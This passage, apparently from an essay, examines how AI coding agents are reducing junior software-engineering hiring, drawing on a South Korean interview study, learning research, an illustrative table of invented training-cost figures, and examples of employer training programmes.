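The same founder asked the question that gave the study its title, and said nobody had an answer. He started out as a part-time developer, writing code to order, debugging every day and testing whatever came back. He credits this drudgery with getting him where he is now, but he no longer thinks it's worth paying a junior to do that kind of work.

In March 2026, Yu and Moon interviewed six senior engineers and eight people they call juniors, for about 50 minutes each. The seniors had at least six years of experience. The juniors were students or recent graduates who hadn't yet started their careers, so what the study reports about junior engineers' jobs comes from the seniors.

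Most of the seniors said AI had let them take on tasks they would once have given to juniors, such as simple coding, documentation and first attempts at debugging. Yu and Moon call this "absorption". Raymond and Dillon suspected this reallocation but couldn't observe it in their hiring records.

Both groups thought that people who learn with AI miss the experience of getting things wrong. A senior said that seniors are people who know how work should not be done, and that juniors no longer see the bad examples. One student said, "I don't know what not to do." Another student had presented AI-generated material during an internship without understanding it or having time to check it.

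Yu and Moon connect these remarks to two ideas from the psychology of learning. Manu Kapur found that people who first struggle with an unfamiliar problem, and fail, often understand it better than people who are taught the solution straight away. Robert Bjork's "desirable difficulties" are conditions that slow learners down but help them remember. An agent that fixes a bug in two minutes removes the difficulty. That could weaken the skill juniors now need most, because, according to one senior, AI has made code easy to generate but hard to verify.

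The best example in the study is a student who took one course where AI couldn't do the assignments and a similar one where it could. He got the same grade in both, but felt he had learned far more in the first, while the second had mainly made him better at using GPT. This is one student's impression of two different courses, so Yu and Moon are too generous in describing it as a nearly controlled comparison. The trials of learning with AI gave mixed results, so it would be wrong to assume that everyone learns less with it.

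Students who wanted to do the work themselves found it hard to avoid using AI. The student who took the two courses did his assignments alone at first, but his classmates used AI and got nearly perfect scores, so he began using it too to protect his grades. Another said that learning has to be somewhat inefficient, but used AI anyway. Employers may therefore find grades a less reliable measure than they used to be of what graduates can do unaided.

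The seniors were more relaxed. One said he would give a lot of credit to an applicant who had worked directly with real data, but that companies could no longer wait for juniors to gain experience. Another thought today's juniors were stuck in between, and expected children who grow up building things with AI to start work with a senior's abilities. He may be right, since earlier generations of programmers also skipped skills that their elders thought essential, but none of these children has yet had to maintain a company's systems for ten years.

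The study's fourteen participants came from the researchers' own networks, so it can't show how common any of this is. South Korea is also a special case because its big technology companies have largely stopped recruiting graduates in annual groups, and its labour laws protect existing staff, so newcomers bear most of the burden of any change. The paper is also inconsistent about the founder's experience, giving it as six to seven years in one place and more than twelve in another. Still, the study shows how a sensible manager could eliminate entry-level jobs while worrying about the consequences.

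### Replacing the work and replacing the future senior

When the founder says that dismissing juniors had no impact, he means that his company produced as much as before. He said this less than a year after they left, too early to see the effect of losing people who might have become senior engineers in five or ten years. As with the decision to split the online shop's database, the most important feedback on a decision to stop hiring juniors comes years later.

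An agent can replace what a junior produces today without replacing the experienced engineer that the junior would have become. Whether an employer should pay for the second depends on the race that Rayo describes, between a smaller profit from an apprentice's work and a larger one from the trained engineer. Suppose a junior costs a company $100,000 a year and takes two years to train. The other numbers here are also invented:

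| | Before agents | With agents | With agents, and trained engineers worth more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a junior's work per year | $80,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Loss over two years of training | $40,000 | $160,000 | $160,000 |
| Yearly profit from the trained engineer | $30,000 | $30,000 | $80,000 |
| Time needed to recover the loss | 1.3 years | 5.3 years | 2 years |

In the second column, the company needs more than five years to recover its loss, and few employers can count on an engineer staying that long after training. In the third, where experienced people become more valuable, as Clark says they do, training is nearly as attractive as before, but only if the company keeps some of the extra value. If rivals like Anthropic bid up the salaries of experienced engineers, the yearly profit shrinks again.

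Employers also have to guess what agents will be able to do by the time a new recruit is experienced. If agents acquire the judgement that companies now look for in seniors, the industry may need far fewer seniors, and a shortage of trainees would do little harm. If they don't, the industry will be short of seniors and unable to train more quickly. Hochstein finds the trend depressing, pointing out that an industry that stops hiring juniors will eventually run out of seniors.

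Hiring juniors doesn't guarantee that they learn, either. In Anthropic's earlier study, some engineers said that colleagues now took their questions to Claude first, which left fewer chances for mentoring. One senior engineer said that "more junior people don't come to me with questions as often". This saves the senior time and may get the junior a faster answer, but neither finds out what the junior has misunderstood.

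### Training as a separate purpose

The team at the Korean used-goods company calls its training "first step, one step, big step". A newcomer starts by finding a trivial flaw in one of the company's products, such as a missing full stop, then fixes it, submits the change for review and takes it through to release. Later tasks are bigger, and the team doesn't tell the newcomer how to solve them. The newcomer has to define the problem, work out which senior colleagues to consult, and explain the result. In the last stage, the team just asks the newcomer to find a problem and try to fix it.

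An agent could add the full stop in seconds, so the task is useful only for teaching the newcomer how a change reaches customers and who has to agree to it. Much of this may not be written down. The later tasks give practice in deciding what needs doing, a skill that Anthropic's interviewers look for and that agents are said to be bad at. But Yu and Moon don't report whether this training produces better engineers, or how many newcomers the company takes on.

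Interviews have changed less than employers' stated criteria. Hochstein suspects that companies such as Anthropic still try to infer judgement from the usual coding and system-design questions, and he found no sign in the study of an interview designed specifically to test it. Yu and Moon propose that employers assess whether juniors can recognise their own gaps and mistakes while using AI. An interviewer could do this by giving a candidate plausible but faulty AI-written code, though their paper doesn't describe a company that does so.

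Yu and Moon also point to industries that automated long before software did. The US aviation regulator urges airlines to let pilots fly by hand often enough to maintain their skills. Operators of American nuclear plants must train regularly in simulators for emergencies they rarely face. These measures mostly preserve the skills of people who already have them, so they are only a partial model for training beginners. They also come from regulators that cover a whole industry, whereas a software company that pays for training when its rivals do not risks losing the people it trains.

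Anthropic's own measures are for existing employees. Token Runner lists shares in the company, an early-warning system for jobs at risk, and moves to other teams. Long-serving staff were 50% more likely to change departments in any given month of 2026 than in 2025. Wilmers and colleagues admit that these measures don't directly address the fall in junior hiring, since they don't help people the company never hired, and call for government support with retraining and incomes.
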